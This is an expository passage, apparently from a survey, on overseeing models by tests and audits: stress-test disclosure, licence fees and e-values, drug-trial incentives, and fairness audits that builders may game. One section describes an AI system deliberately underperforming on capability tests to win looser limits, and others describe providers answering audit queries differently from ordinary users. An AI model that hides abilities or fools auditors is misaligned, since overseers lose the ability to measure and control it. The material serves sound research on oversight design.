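Suppose a sound loan would earn a bank $10 million if the bank passes the regulator's secret test, but failing would cost it $40 million. If the loan has a 25% chance of making the bank fail, the bank expects 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −$2.5 million and doesn't lend. If the regulator makes the test easier and the chance of failure falls to 10%, the bank expects to gain $5 million and makes the loan, but some bad loans will also pass. Leitner and Williams find that an easier test can solve the problem of too little investment, but that some disclosure may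 still be better, for example if a shortage of capital wouldn't do much harm.

The Federal Reserve has moved towards disclosure. In December 2024, it said it would revise its stress test, and banking groups sued it that month for more transparency and a say in the rules. It published proposals in 2025 and adopted them with few changes on September 30, 2026, by a vote of 6 to 1. The Federal Reserve will invite public comment on its scenarios and models every year and average the results over two years (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). The averaging starts in 2028, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, 2026). The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in required capital without much effect on the overall level.

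Shortly before the vote, the Federal Reserve planned to disclose its stress-test models' equations, variables, coefficients and known limitations, according to 金融界's *美联储拟公开压力测试模型与计算公式，资本缓冲改用近两次测试均值* (2026). A bank could use this information to find where the test is lenient. Outside experts could also use it to find errors, and if the Federal Reserve corrected them quickly, the test would be harder to game.

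Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and banks' resilience, 凤凰网 reports. Under one provision, banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count. This should limit gaming a little, because a bank that arranges its trades to do well in one shock could still do badly in the other.

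An overseer can disclose some things more safely than others. Banks have little room to game a scenario that the overseer publishes after recording their portfolios, but they can exploit published equations until the overseer changes them. The overseer could also explain its method in full but keep some test cases secret.

### Limits on what a model can save

Regulators have also reduced how much capital a bank can save by using its own models. The Basel Committee's 2017 reforms restrict some modelling choices and add an *output floor*. Once the floor is fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the total under the standard risk weights.

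The German data allow a rough estimate of such a floor's effect. With a standard weight of 100%, a bank that held only loans from the group with the lowest reported risk would need at least 0.725 × €8 = €5.80 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending. Under its own models it would have needed €1.90, while the actual defaults implied €6.10. The floor would correct almost all of the understatement without anyone having to prove the bank's model wrong.

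However, the floor applies to the whole bank, so a bank with a mix of loans could still understate the risk of some of them. In the German sample, the average risk weight was 49% for loans under the banks' own models and 62% for their other loans. The ratio is about 80%, so a floor of 72.5% might not have affected a typical bank, though this is only a rough guide because the two averages cover different loans. The floor would also require a bank with very safe loans to hold more capital than its risk justifies.

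Researchers disagree about whether such limits are wise. Behn and colleagues see their findings as support for simpler rules that give banks less discretion. Colliard argues that floors and similar limits can make misreporting worse because they mainly restrict the banks with the safest loans. Those banks then lend less, interest rates rise, and riskier banks gain more from understating their risk so that they can lend more. If misreporting isn't penalized, Colliard would instead make required capital respond less to the bank's estimate across the whole range, so that understating risk lowers the requirement by less.

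Sizova criticises the latest Basel rules for halving the extra capital that banks must hold when their trading models have too many exceptions. The basic multiplier also falls by half, from 3 to 1.5, so the largest penalty is still a third of the normal requirement. Even with that penalty, a bank that understates its risk by more than a quarter could hold less capital than if it had reported the risk accurately, unless its supervisor stops it from using the model.

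## Licences that only compliant builders want to buy

Under the Basel rules for trading, a bank can gain by understating its risk, even after paying the penalty. An overseer that controls both the cost of entering a market and the reward for entering can set them so that a builder with a bad model expects to gain nothing. The builder also reveals some of what it knows about its model by deciding whether to pay.

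### The fee, the return and the test

The overseer charges a fee C to test a model. A builder whose model passes may earn up to R from it, and a builder whose model fails loses the fee. Suppose a non-compliant model passes with probability α, the test's *false-positive rate*. A builder that knows its model is non-compliant then expects

profit = αR − C

This is zero or less as long as α is at most C/R.

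With a fee of $15,000 and a maximum return of $250,000, the overseer needs a test that passes non-compliant models at most 6% of the time. A non-compliant builder then expects a return of at most $15,000, which only covers the fee. A compliant builder whose model passes half the time expects a return of $125,000, for a profit of $110,000. Trying again doesn't help the non-compliant builder, because at a 6% pass rate it would need about 17 attempts on average and would pay about $250,000 in fees for a return of $250,000.

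Statisticians usually set the false-positive rate at 5% whatever is at stake. In this example, a 5% test would deter non-compliant builders from a market worth $250,000 but not from one worth $400,000. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes ordinary testing as not incentive compatible, because it doesn't discourage a company that knows its drug is a placebo from running a trial and hoping to get lucky.

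### Drug approval

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, developed the idea for drug companies. In their opening example, a trial costs $10 million, and ineffective drugs pass 5% of the time while effective ones pass 80% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug would lose $5 million on average, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average and runs it. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% makes the trial unprofitable again for companies with ineffective drugs.

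They also estimated what a company could expect to gain from testing a placebo under simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's standards, assuming the trials cost $50 million in total.

| What the company must show | Chance a placebo passes | Approval worth $1bn | Approval worth $10bn | Approval worth $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in both of two trials | 0.0625% | −$49m | −$44m | +$13m |
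| Strong success in one trial | 0.5% | −$45m | $0 | +$450m |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1m | +$444m | +$4.9bn |

The first standard deters bluffing for all but the most profitable drugs. The third is looser than the agency's normal practice, though the agency did approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. These figures leave out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for a drug with weak evidence, all of which make bluffing less attractive.

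A licence doesn't have to be all or nothing. The overseer can instead let the builder's maximum profit rise with the strength of the evidence:

maximum profit = C × score

The score must average at most 1 if the product is bad. Statisticians call such a score an *e-value*. One example is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the product works divided by its probability if it doesn't. Suppose a working screening tool finds 60% of tumours and a bad one finds 30%. The score is 0.6/0.3 = 2 for each tumour found and 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 for each one missed. A bad tool averages 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.57 = 1, so its vendor expects only to get the fee back. A working tool averages 1.43. The scores for separate tumours multiply, so a working tool's licence grows quickly as the test includes more tumours.

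Bates and colleagues prove that every licence that is unprofitable for bad builders has this form. They also prove that only such licences protect the overseer in the worst case, when nearly all applicants are bad. If bad builders can profit in that case, the overseer would do better to approve nobody.

The overseer can let the builder propose any licence that meets the condition. A builder with one well-defined claim to prove, and at most R to earn, does best with a pass-or-fail test whose false-positive rate is C/R. Builders with larger markets therefore choose stricter tests, even if the overseer doesn't know how large each market is. In one of the paper's examples, a company that can earn five times its trial cost would choose a test with a 20% false-positive rate. This raises an effective drug's chance of approval to 56%, from 26% under the usual 5% test, and companies with ineffective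 drugs still have no reason to enter.

### When the builder also chooses the size of the test

Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, let companies decide how many patients to enrol as well as whether to run a trial. A larger trial doesn't help an ineffective drug, so a company with such a drug would run the smallest trial allowed. In their model, a drug that is exactly as good as existing treatments passes with a probability equal to the test's threshold. It follows that companies with ineffective drugs stay out if the threshold is below

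critical threshold = cost of the smallest trial / revenue if approved

This is again C/R. A regulator gains nothing by going below it, because no ineffective drugs enter at C/R and a stricter test would only keep more of the effective ones off the market.

A typical heart drug has fixed costs of $141 million, a cost of $128,000 per trial patient and revenue of $3.56 billion. If the smallest trial had 300 patients, the critical threshold would be 5.0%. Hossain and colleagues find that the conventional 5% threshold suits drugs with roughly the median revenue in each of three categories. For a cancer drug that earns $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 10% and 20%. They worry that a 5% threshold discourages companies from developing effective drugs for rare diseases, because those drugs earn less.

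Their figures probably make the case for looser tests look stronger than it is. The agency typically expects two successful trials, so an ineffective drug's chance of approval is far below 5%. The fixed costs also include research and development, with a median of about $650 million for cancer drugs. A company with a failed drug on the shelf has already spent that money, so only the cost of the trial can deter it. For a drug worth $10 billion, C/R is 6.5% if C is $650 million but only 0.5% if C is the $50 million that Bates and colleagues assume. Similarly, once a lender has trained a prediction algorithm, the training costs no longer discourage the lender from submitting it, so the fee has to be charged at the test.

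Hossain and colleagues also show how a regulator could misread the results of a looser test. Companies whose drugs are only slightly better than existing ones may start to apply, and many of those drugs will fail the test. The failure rate among effective drugs can then rise, even though a larger number of effective drugs are reaching the market.

### Which requirements a licence can enforce

Singh and colleagues apply licences to AI models that the overseer can only query. The overseer judges a model by its *evidence distribution*, or how often the model produces each possible test result. A requirement divides these distributions into compliant and non-compliant. The overseer offers a menu of licences π, each setting a payment π(z) between 0 and R for every possible result z. The menu must meet two conditions.

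- **Obedience:** for every non-compliant distribution P and every licence π on the menu, E_P[π(z)] ≤ C.
- **Feasibility:** for every compliant distribution Q, at least one licence π on the menu has E_Q[π(z)] > C.

Obedience means that no non-compliant builder can expect to profit from a menu of licences, and feasibility means that every compliant builder can. Singh and colleagues prove that a menu with both properties exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a closed, convex set. A set is *convex* if every mixture of its members is a member, and *closed* if it includes its boundary.

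Convexity is necessary because an expected payment is an average. If builders using either of two non-compliant models expect at most C from every licence on a menu, a builder that uses one model for half its cases and the other for the rest also expects at most C, so the menu doesn't attract that builder either. If the requirement counts the mixture as compliant, the menu fails the feasibility condition.

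The set has to be closed for a similar reason. Suppose the rule allows error rates up to and including 10%. Expected payments for models with error rates just above 10% must be at most C. Because expected payments change smoothly, the expected payment for a model at exactly 10% can't be more than C either. The overseer therefore has to require error rates strictly below 10%.

If the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex, then for each compliant distribution some way of scoring results gives it a higher average than any non-compliant one. The overseer can scale the scores so that the best non-compliant model earns exactly the licence price C on average, while the compliant model makes a profit. The set is always closed and convex when the rule limits a single average, such as the overall error rate.

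Singh and colleagues illustrate the problem with three banned distributions over three possible results.

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First banned distribution | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Second banned distribution | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Third banned distribution | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Equal mixture of the three | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

A builder with three banned models can pick one at random for each case. Over 5,000 cases, each of the three results will then occur about 1,667 times. Under each banned distribution, one of the results would occur only about 1,500 times, and the difference is too large to be chance. An overseer that compares the evidence with each banned distribution separately will therefore conclude that the builder is using none of them and grant the licence. In the simulation, this overseer paid the builder, while one that tested against every mixture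 of the banned distributions did not.

### Checklists

Regulators often require a model to pass every item on a list. This usually makes the set of non-compliant models non-convex, meaning that a random mix of two non-compliant models can be compliant. Suppose a model's error rate must be below 10% in each of two groups. One model has error rates of 0% and 18%, and another has 18% and 0%. Both fail, but a builder that picks between them with equal probability for each prediction gets an expected error rate of 9% in each group, which passes.

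The overseer can make builders comply again by banning the *convex hull*, which is all the non-compliant distributions and their mixtures. But this also excludes compliant models. In this example, the hull includes every model whose two error rates add up to 10% or more, so a single model with error rates of 6% and 6% would lose its licence. Half of all compliant combinations of error rates would become non-compliant. The ban is even more restrictive when the rule limits the approval gap between men and women in either direction. A model that favours men and one that favours women can mix to a gap of zero, so the hull can include models that treat the two groups equally.

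Singh and colleagues suggest limiting a weighted average across groups instead of setting a separate limit for each group. Such a limit is enforceable, but in this example, setting it at 10% would allow the model with error rates of 0% and 18%.

The theorem covers only payments that depend on a single draw from the evidence distribution, so it is less restrictive than it looks. Suppose an overseer bans coins with two heads and coins with two tails but allows fair coins. One toss of a fair coin looks like one toss of a banned coin chosen at random, so no payment based on one toss can favour the fair coin over both banned coins. But if the overseer tosses the same coin twice and pays only when the results differ, a fair coin earns the payment half the time and a banned coin never does.

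Real tests cover many cases, so an overseer can often enforce a checklist by testing each requirement separately and licensing only builders that pass every test. If each test wrongly passes a builder that fails its requirement 6% of the time, a builder that fails any requirement has at most a 6% chance of passing every test. A compliant builder that passes each of two tests 90% of the time passes both at least 80% of the time. Builders that only just meet several requirements might still choose not to buy a licence.

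The builder that switches between two models would pass these tests too. Its mixture does have an error rate of 9% in each group, so an overseer that cares only about error rates has little reason to object. An overseer that objects to the models themselves, for example because each relies on a forbidden input, would have a better reason to ban the mixture.

### Betting on one case at a time

An overseer that monitors a model in use gets its evidence gradually. For this situation, Singh and colleagues use *testing by betting*, in which the builder bets on its own model's results. The licence starts at the value of the fee. Before each case, the builder chooses a stake λ, and after the case

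new value = old value × (1 + λ(h − τ))

where h is the model's score on the case and τ is the average score it has to beat. The licence can't fall below zero, and the overseer never pays more than R.

Suppose a model has to be right more than 80% of the time. With a stake of 0.625, each right answer multiplies the licence's value by 1.125 and each wrong answer halves it. A model that is right exactly 80% of the time has an average multiplier of 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so the builder can't expect to get back more than its fee, however long the test runs. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the value typically grows by 3.7% per case, rising from $15,000 to $250,000 in about 77 cases. A confident builder can bet more, but with a stake of 1.25, one wrong answer would reduce the value to zero.

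A non-compliant builder's chance of ever reaching $250,000 is at most 15/250, or 6%, even if the overseer checks after every case. An overseer that kept checking an ordinary 5% test and stopped at the first good result would pass far more than 5% of non-compliant models.

Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, consider builders that can stop whenever they choose. If the overseer pays only at the end, a contract deters every non-compliant builder if and only if its average value to such a builder is no more than the fee, however the builder decides when to stop. The betting licence meets this condition.

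Paying along the way is harder, because the overseer can't take money back if later results are bad. If it paid for the highest value the licence had ever reached, a non-compliant builder could expect up to about $57,000 for a $15,000 fee. Chugg and colleagues propose milestone payments instead. A non-compliant builder's licence has at most a 1/a chance of ever growing to a times its starting value, so the overseer can pay r at each milestone a as long as

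sum of r/a over all milestones ≤ C

With a $15,000 fee, the overseer could pay $24,000 when the licence doubles in value, $6,000 when it reaches four times its starting value and $12,000 when it reaches eight times. Or it could pay $3,000, $6,000 and $96,000 at the same points. The second schedule pays a good builder much more in total, but makes it wait. In simulations, patient builders that used a simple fixed stake earned at least 98% of the best possible return under either kind of schedule. When builders valued money 10% less for each round of waiting, one common way of choosing the stake earned only 63% of the best possible return under the late-payment schedule. Builders that had to estimate their model's accuracy as they went earned less than those that knew it.

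### The Waterbirds and fairness experiments

Singh and colleagues tested licences on Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water, so a model can do well by using the background instead of the bird. The researchers trained one neural network in the usual way and another with Group-DRO, a method designed to improve accuracy on whichever group of images the model classifies worst. The overseer wanted to exclude models that relied on backgrounds. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the Group-DRO model's licence grew to the cap, while the ordinary model's licence never recovered the fee.

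Nearly all the difference came from birds on unusual backgrounds, which make up half of the test images but only 5% of the training images. If the test had used the same mix as the training data, the overseer would have needed about ten times as many test images to get the same number of hard cases.

The overseer in the experiment also started with the non-compliant builder's model, which it would rarely have. The banned set consisted of that ordinary model, a model that guessed at random, and mixtures of the two. A different model that relied just as heavily on backgrounds would fall outside this set and count as compliant. The result shows that a licence can distinguish an applicant's model from a known bad one, which is much easier than detecting any forbidden method.

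In the fairness experiment, the overseer allowed a gap of less than 60 percentage points between two groups' approval rates. For each bet, it took one person from each group and checked whether the model treated them differently. It did not need a list of bad models. Simulated builders approved 10% of one group and a larger share of the other. Builders with gaps of 60 points stayed out, and those with gaps of 45 points or less took part. A builder with a gap of 50 points complied but could also stay out.

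Singh and colleagues explain that the measure overstates the gap. When the true gap is 50 points, the model treats 58% of pairs differently, just below the limit. With the fee and cap from the Waterbirds experiment, a builder with this gap would need roughly 3,400 pairs to reach the cap, while a builder with a 40-point gap would need about 140.

The measure would fail under a more realistic limit, such as 5 points. A lender that approves half of each group has no gap in approval rates but treats half of all pairs differently, so it could never expect to profit from the licence. An overseer could instead run two bets and pay the builder the smaller of the two payouts. One bet would be that the first group's approval rate exceeds the second's by less than 5 points, and the other would be the same bet with the groups swapped. A builder that broke the limit in either direction would expect at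 most its fee back. A lender with no gap would eventually profit, but it would need more than a thousand pairs to reach the cap.

### Builders that aren't sure about their models

The guarantee that non-compliant builders stay out assumes that they know they are non-compliant. Suppose a builder thinks its model has a 1% chance of complying. With a 6% false-positive rate and a 50% chance that a compliant model passes, the model has a 6.44% chance of passing, and the builder expects a profit of $1,100. If every applicant were like this one, 92% of the models that passed would be non-compliant.

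*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) models a company that has only a private estimate of its product's quality and stays out if it expects to lose money. Such a company enters only if it believes that its chance of passing is at least C/R. If these beliefs are accurate on average, it follows that

share of passing models that are non-compliant ≤ α ÷ (C/R)

When α equals C/R, this limit is 100%, so it rules nothing out. To keep the share below 10% in the example, the overseer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 6% to 0.6%. It would then need more test cases to give compliant builders a reasonable chance of passing. Overconfident builders would weaken even this guarantee, because they enter when they shouldn't.

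A builder's attitude to risk also affects whether it buys a licence. A builder that dislikes risk will never enter when it expects to lose money, but it may also stay out when it expects to gain. If a compliant model has a 10% chance of passing, its builder expects a profit of $10,000 but loses its fee nine times in ten, which a small company might not be able to afford. In *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), the reward for passing is also uncertain, which adds to the risk. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that licences could raise the cost of entry and favour large, established companies. But a start-up spending its investors' money may not mind losing the fee. If the people making the decision bear only half the fee, the false-positive rate has to be half as high to deter them.

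### Limiting revenue and choosing the test cases

Licences also depend on the overseer's power to limit what a builder earns. If a model could earn $1 million instead of $250,000, a 6% chance of passing would be worth $60,000, and a $15,000 fee would not deter a builder with that chance. The Food and Drug Administration doesn't cap drug companies' profits, and a lending regulator doesn't normally cap what a lender earns from a credit model. Without a cap, the overseer has to estimate the builder's revenue. If its estimate is too low, bad builders enter, and if it is too high, good builders with small markets stay out.

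A hospital could write a contract under which a vendor pays $15,000 for a trial of its screening tool and the hospital pays the vendor $250,000 if the tool passes. The vendor might also value the hospital's approval for other reasons, such as winning customers elsewhere, so the hospital should set a stricter test than the payments alone would require.

The test cases have to resemble the cases the overseer cares about, and the builder must not be able to prepare for them. A credit model could still pass in good years and then fail in a recession, a problem shared by other checks on outcomes. The overseer could hold back part of the payment until a recession came, but few lenders would agree to wait that long. The overseer could also include records from past recessions in the test, if it has enough of them.

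### Systems that can hide what they can do

A builder gains nothing by failing a licence test, but an AI system might gain by failing a test of its abilities if a high score would lead to tighter restrictions. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study an overseer that knows neither what an AI system wants nor what it can do. The system can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks, and they prove a version of the revelation principle for this case. In their main example, the overseer tests the system and then limits its actions, for instance with a spending limit. The limit must never become tighter as the score rises. If a weak system may spend $80 and a strong one only $60, the strong system will underperform to get the higher limit. This isn't a problem when more capable systems have aims closer to the overseer's, because the overseer wants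 to give them more freedom anyway. Testing then works as well as knowing each system's aims and abilities exactly. If aims instead move further from the overseer's as capability increases, testing achieves nothing, and the overseer does best with a single limit for every system. They assume the overseer knows how aims vary with ability, and so which case applies, but for real AI systems this is still uncertain.

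## Testing a black box by queries when the builder responds

A licence test, like any test by queries, shows the overseer how the model treats real customers only if the model treats them the same way as the test cases.

### An honest builder

Suppose a regulator wants to measure the gap between two groups' approval rates at a lender. The lender answers every query with the model it uses for customers, and it won't change the model later. The regulator picks n realistic applicants at random from each group, submits them and compares the approval rates. If both rates are near p, it can be 95% confident of being within e of the true gap with

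n per group = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96/e)²

With approval rates near one half and a margin of two percentage points, n is about 4,800 queries per group. A one-point margin takes four times as many. Auditing a lender that approves about 85% of both groups takes about 2,450 queries per group at the two-point margin, because the lender's answers vary less. The formula doesn't depend on how complicated the model is or how many types of applicant exist.

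A regulator that knows what kind of model the lender uses often needs fewer queries. Suppose the lender approves everyone with a credit score above a single cut-off between 300 and 850. The regulator can submit an applicant from the middle of the range, see which half contains the cut-off, and repeat within that half. Ten queries are enough to find the cut-off. The regulator can then calculate the gap from data on the two groups' credit scores.

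*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) extends this idea to linear models, which approve applicants whose weighted features add up to more than a cut-off. The number of queries grows roughly with the number of features and depends little on the margin. With 20 features, the procedure would take roughly a thousand queries, compared with 9,600 for random sampling. But many of the queries would describe applicants with impossibly extreme features, which a real lender's system might reject as invalid. The result also assumes that the features follow a normal distribution in each group and that the regulator knows that distribution.

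Researchers are still studying how to choose queries well. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves a minimum number of queries that any auditor needs to compare several groups. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) applies query selection to language models and warns that one selection method can concentrate queries on a narrow range of inputs and bias the result.

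### A model that changes after the audit

The regulator's estimate describes the model on the day of the audit, and lenders retrain their models regularly. Yan and Zhang assume that the lender may later switch to any model in an agreed class, as long as the new model repeats the audited answers. The regulator could catch any other change by resubmitting the old cases. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) likewise lets the deployed model differ in any way outside the audited cases. The regulator's real uncertainty is then

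range = largest gap − smallest gap, among all models that fit the answers

Yan and Zhang call an audit *manipulation-proof* to within e if its estimate is within e of the gap under each of these models.

For example, suppose each of two groups consists of five equally common profiles, and the regulator queries three in each.

| Group | Approved among the three queried | Possible approvals among all five | Possible approval rate |
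|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 to 4 | 40% to 80% |
| B | 2 | 2 to 4 | 40% to 80% |

The audit finds no gap, but the true gap could be anywhere from 40 points in favour of group A to 40 points in favour of group B.

Knowing the class of model can narrow the range without any more queries. Suppose the five profiles in each group differ only in income, and the regulator knows that the lender approves everyone above an income cut-off, which may differ between the groups. The regulator queries the middle profile first. If the lender approves it, it must also approve the two richer ones, so the regulator queries a poorer one next. If the lender refuses it, the regulator queries a richer one. Three queries per group are always enough to settle all five decisions, which reduces the range to zero.

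But the regulator has to choose its queries well. If it queried the two lowest incomes and the highest, and the lender approved only the highest, the two profiles in between would remain uncertain and the range would still be 80 points.

Yan and Zhang show that finding the best sequence of queries is computationally intractable in general. In their practical method, the auditor searches among the models that fit the answers so far for the two with the largest and smallest gaps. If the two gaps are close enough, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint. Otherwise it queries cases whose answers will rule out at least one of these models or its current guess at the lender's model. The auditor must fit new models at every step, which is feasible for a small linear model but takes a lot of computation for a large neural network.

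A regulator that can return unannounced can simply send another 4,800 random queries per group, which would measure the new model as accurately as the old one if the lender still answered honestly. The range matters most when a regulator certifies a model once and won't look again for a year. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies such audits, where the owner may update the model after the audit.

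### Why flexible models are harder to audit

In the five-profile example without a known cut-off, the lender's answer about one profile revealed nothing about any other. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that for a model this flexible

range = 2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried)

where 1 stands for 100 percentage points. With three fifths of each group queried, the range is 0.8, as in the table. If each group had a million equally common profiles, 4,800 queries per group would leave a range of 199 points out of a possible 200. To get within two points either way, the regulator would have to query 98% of the profiles.

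No way of choosing cases within a group beats random sampling here, because only the share of each group queried matters. But how the auditor divides its queries between groups can matter. Suppose a minority has 1,000 profiles and a majority has 9,000. If the auditor divides 1,000 queries in proportion to group size, the range is 180 points, but if it uses them all to query the whole minority, the range is 100 points.

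Like Fudenberg and Liang's worst case, these ranges are too pessimistic for an ordinary lender, because they include models that approve every unqueried person in one group and none in the other.

Godinot and colleagues also tested models used in practice, from linear models to boosted trees, on data about students, criminal defendants and incomes. They measured each model's *capacity*, meaning how well it can fit randomly assigned labels, and calculated the range after an audit of a tenth of the cases. The range grew with capacity. In the student and income data, it came close to the theoretical maximum for the most flexible models. It grew less in the defendant data, where no model had much capacity.

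The models tuned only for accuracy were mostly easy to audit in the two larger datasets, with ranges near zero, which is good news for auditing honest builders. But choosing the hardest-to-audit settings usually reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, so an overseer can't rely on the profit motive to keep a builder's model easy to audit. The overseer could ask builders to justify settings that add flexibility without improving accuracy. Blattner and colleagues leave this drawback out of their case for allowing complex models because they assume that the overseer's description of the model is correct.

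Godinot and colleagues claim a similar result for models that can fit any audited answers and still follow a chosen pattern elsewhere with few errors, but their evidence is weaker. Their printed lower limit on the range is zero or negative whenever the auditor queries the same share of each group.

### Checking the answers against outside knowledge

So far, the lender has given the auditor the same answers as its customers, but a builder that recognises an audit might give different ones. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, discussed below, cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements and removed the advertisements those searches would have shown. The regulators would then have seen fewer scam advertisements than the public did.

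*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the builder's answers with data the auditor has collected independently. Suppose an auditor has records of past loans, half from each group, and 80% of group A repaid and 60% of group B. If the builder's answers approve both groups at the same rate, they must disagree with at least 10% of the records. The auditor sets a limit on disagreements, such as the error rate of the best model it can train, and investigates a builder whose answers exceed the limit.

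The auditor must keep these records secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a builder that knows exactly which answers the auditor would find plausible can always give answers that look both fair and honest. A public dataset is therefore a poor basis for this check. The check also can't detect anything if the records show no gap in approval rates, because the auditor would then expect equal rates.

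In theory, if every plausible set of answers is equally likely, detection becomes almost certain as the audit grows, unless the records show no gap. In experiments, however, some gaps remained undetectable. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained models to predict employment from Minnesota census data and attributes such as smiling from celebrity photographs, then simulated builders that altered the models' answers, which could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. As the audit grew to 5,000 cases, the gap that a builder could hide without exceeding the limit fell to zero for smiling but not for the harder tasks. Smiles are easy to recognise, so accurate models have similar error rates and the auditor can set a strict limit.

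The check can also flag an honest builder. A lender that had adopted a fairer but less accurate model, like those in the credit card experiment, could give the same answers as one that only pretended to. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that an honest builder's answers always fall within the limit. In practice, an auditor should treat a high error rate as a reason to ask for more evidence.

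### Hiding which cases count

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that keeps the builder from knowing which cases the auditor will use. The two sides agree on a large set of candidate cases, and the builder commits to an answer for each. The auditor then looks up the answers for a secret random sample using *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method that lets someone read a record without revealing which one. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, so the builder reveals no more about its model. A lookup takes about a millisecond in a database large enough for a million yes-or-no answers.

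The auditor also includes a few cases for which it already knows how the model treats ordinary users. If the builder has altered the answer to any of them, the auditor has caught it. With k known cases,

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × share of answers altered)^k

where q is the chance that the builder doesn't recognise a known case.

Suppose the auditor tolerates a 10-point gap in approval rates between two groups, the true gap is 20 points, approval rates are near one half, and the audit uses 200 cases from each group. If the builder knows which cases count, it can pass by altering 20 of the 400 answers, or 5%. If the 400 cases are hidden among 2,000, the builder has to allow for an unlucky sample, and to be 95% sure of passing it would have to alter about 174 of the 2,000 answers, or 8.7%. With 20 known cases and q = 0.8, this raises the chance of detection from 56% to 76%. The gain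 comes entirely from the allowance for an unlucky sample. Without it, the builder would alter more answers in the larger set, but still only 5% of them.

Using data on credit card defaults, reoffending and hate speech, Godinot and colleagues calculate that their protocol often roughly doubles the chance of detection. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because their formula gives a number of altered answers that is certainly enough for the builder to pass with the chosen probability, but fewer may be enough.

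The protocol worked badly on the hate-speech data, where the smallest group made up 8% of the cases and the gap was less than one point. Even with 50 known cases, the chance of detection was still very small. A few altered answers can change a small group's rate a lot, so an auditor should use equal numbers from each group where it can. The auditor also needs separate evidence that the committed answers come from the deployed model, because the protocol doesn't prove this.

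### When privacy limits steer the builder's effort

An audit can also distort a builder's priorities even when all its answers are true. An auditor needs personal data to compare error rates between groups, and it may have to protect the privacy of the people in the records. *Differential privacy* does this by adding random noise to the published statistics, so they reveal little about any one person. The auditor divides a limited *privacy budget* among the statistics, and a larger share makes a statistic more precise.

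Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, model a developer who sees how the auditor has divided the budget. In the model, published in May and revised in July, each statistic has a visibility score between 0 and 1. The score depends on the statistic's precision and on how much effort the auditor will put into following up problems. The developer chooses how much work to do on each kind of harm so as to minimise

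sum of (visibility × remaining harm) + cost of the work

while the auditor wants to minimise

sum of (weight × (1 − visibility) × remaining harm)

where the weights reflect how much the auditor cares about each harm. The developer therefore works mostly on the harms that the auditor can see best.

Suppose a screening tool's errors cause 10 units of harm in each of two groups of patients. An amount of work m on one group reduces that group's harm to 10e^(−m) and costs the developer m²/2. The developer can spend at most 0.425 across both groups.

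| Group | Visibility | Harm left if the developer works equally on both | Harm left by the strategic developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Second | 0.1 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Total | | 10.4 | 11.3 |

Total harm rises because each extra bit of work in the same group achieves less. If the auditor gives both groups a weight of 1, its loss rises from 7.8 to 8.9.

Burnat and Davidson's comparison result gives the change in the auditor's loss for any number of statistics:

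change in loss = sum of (weight × (1 − visibility) × change in remaining harm)

The developer's response can also reduce the auditor's loss. If the auditor gave the first group a weight of 5, the loss would fall from 20.3 to 19.1, because the developer would work harder where the auditor cares most. Burnat and Davidson prove that a strategic response always increases this loss, but only for a symmetric case like the example. In that case, two statistics have equal initial harms and costs, the developer spends its whole budget, and the less visible harm counts at least as much as the other after the auditor multiplies its weight by (1 − visibility).

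An auditor that expects this response can divide its budget differently. In one of the paper's examples, the auditor cares three times as much about one of three groups as about each of the others. Moving most of the privacy budget and follow-up effort to that group reduces the auditor's loss by 17% compared with an equal split, but reduces the weighted harm by only 5%. Most of the improvement comes from detecting more of the harm, which is useful only if someone acts on it.

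In simulations, a method that anticipates the developer's response reduced the auditor's loss by 13–20% compared with dividing the privacy budget in proportion to unequal weights. When the total budget was very small, the methods performed about equally well. These results assume that the auditor knows the developer's costs and that the developer responds exactly as predicted. Burnat and Davidson have no data on real developers, and they describe privacy-protected audits of AI harms as a future possibility.

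### How much access an auditor needs

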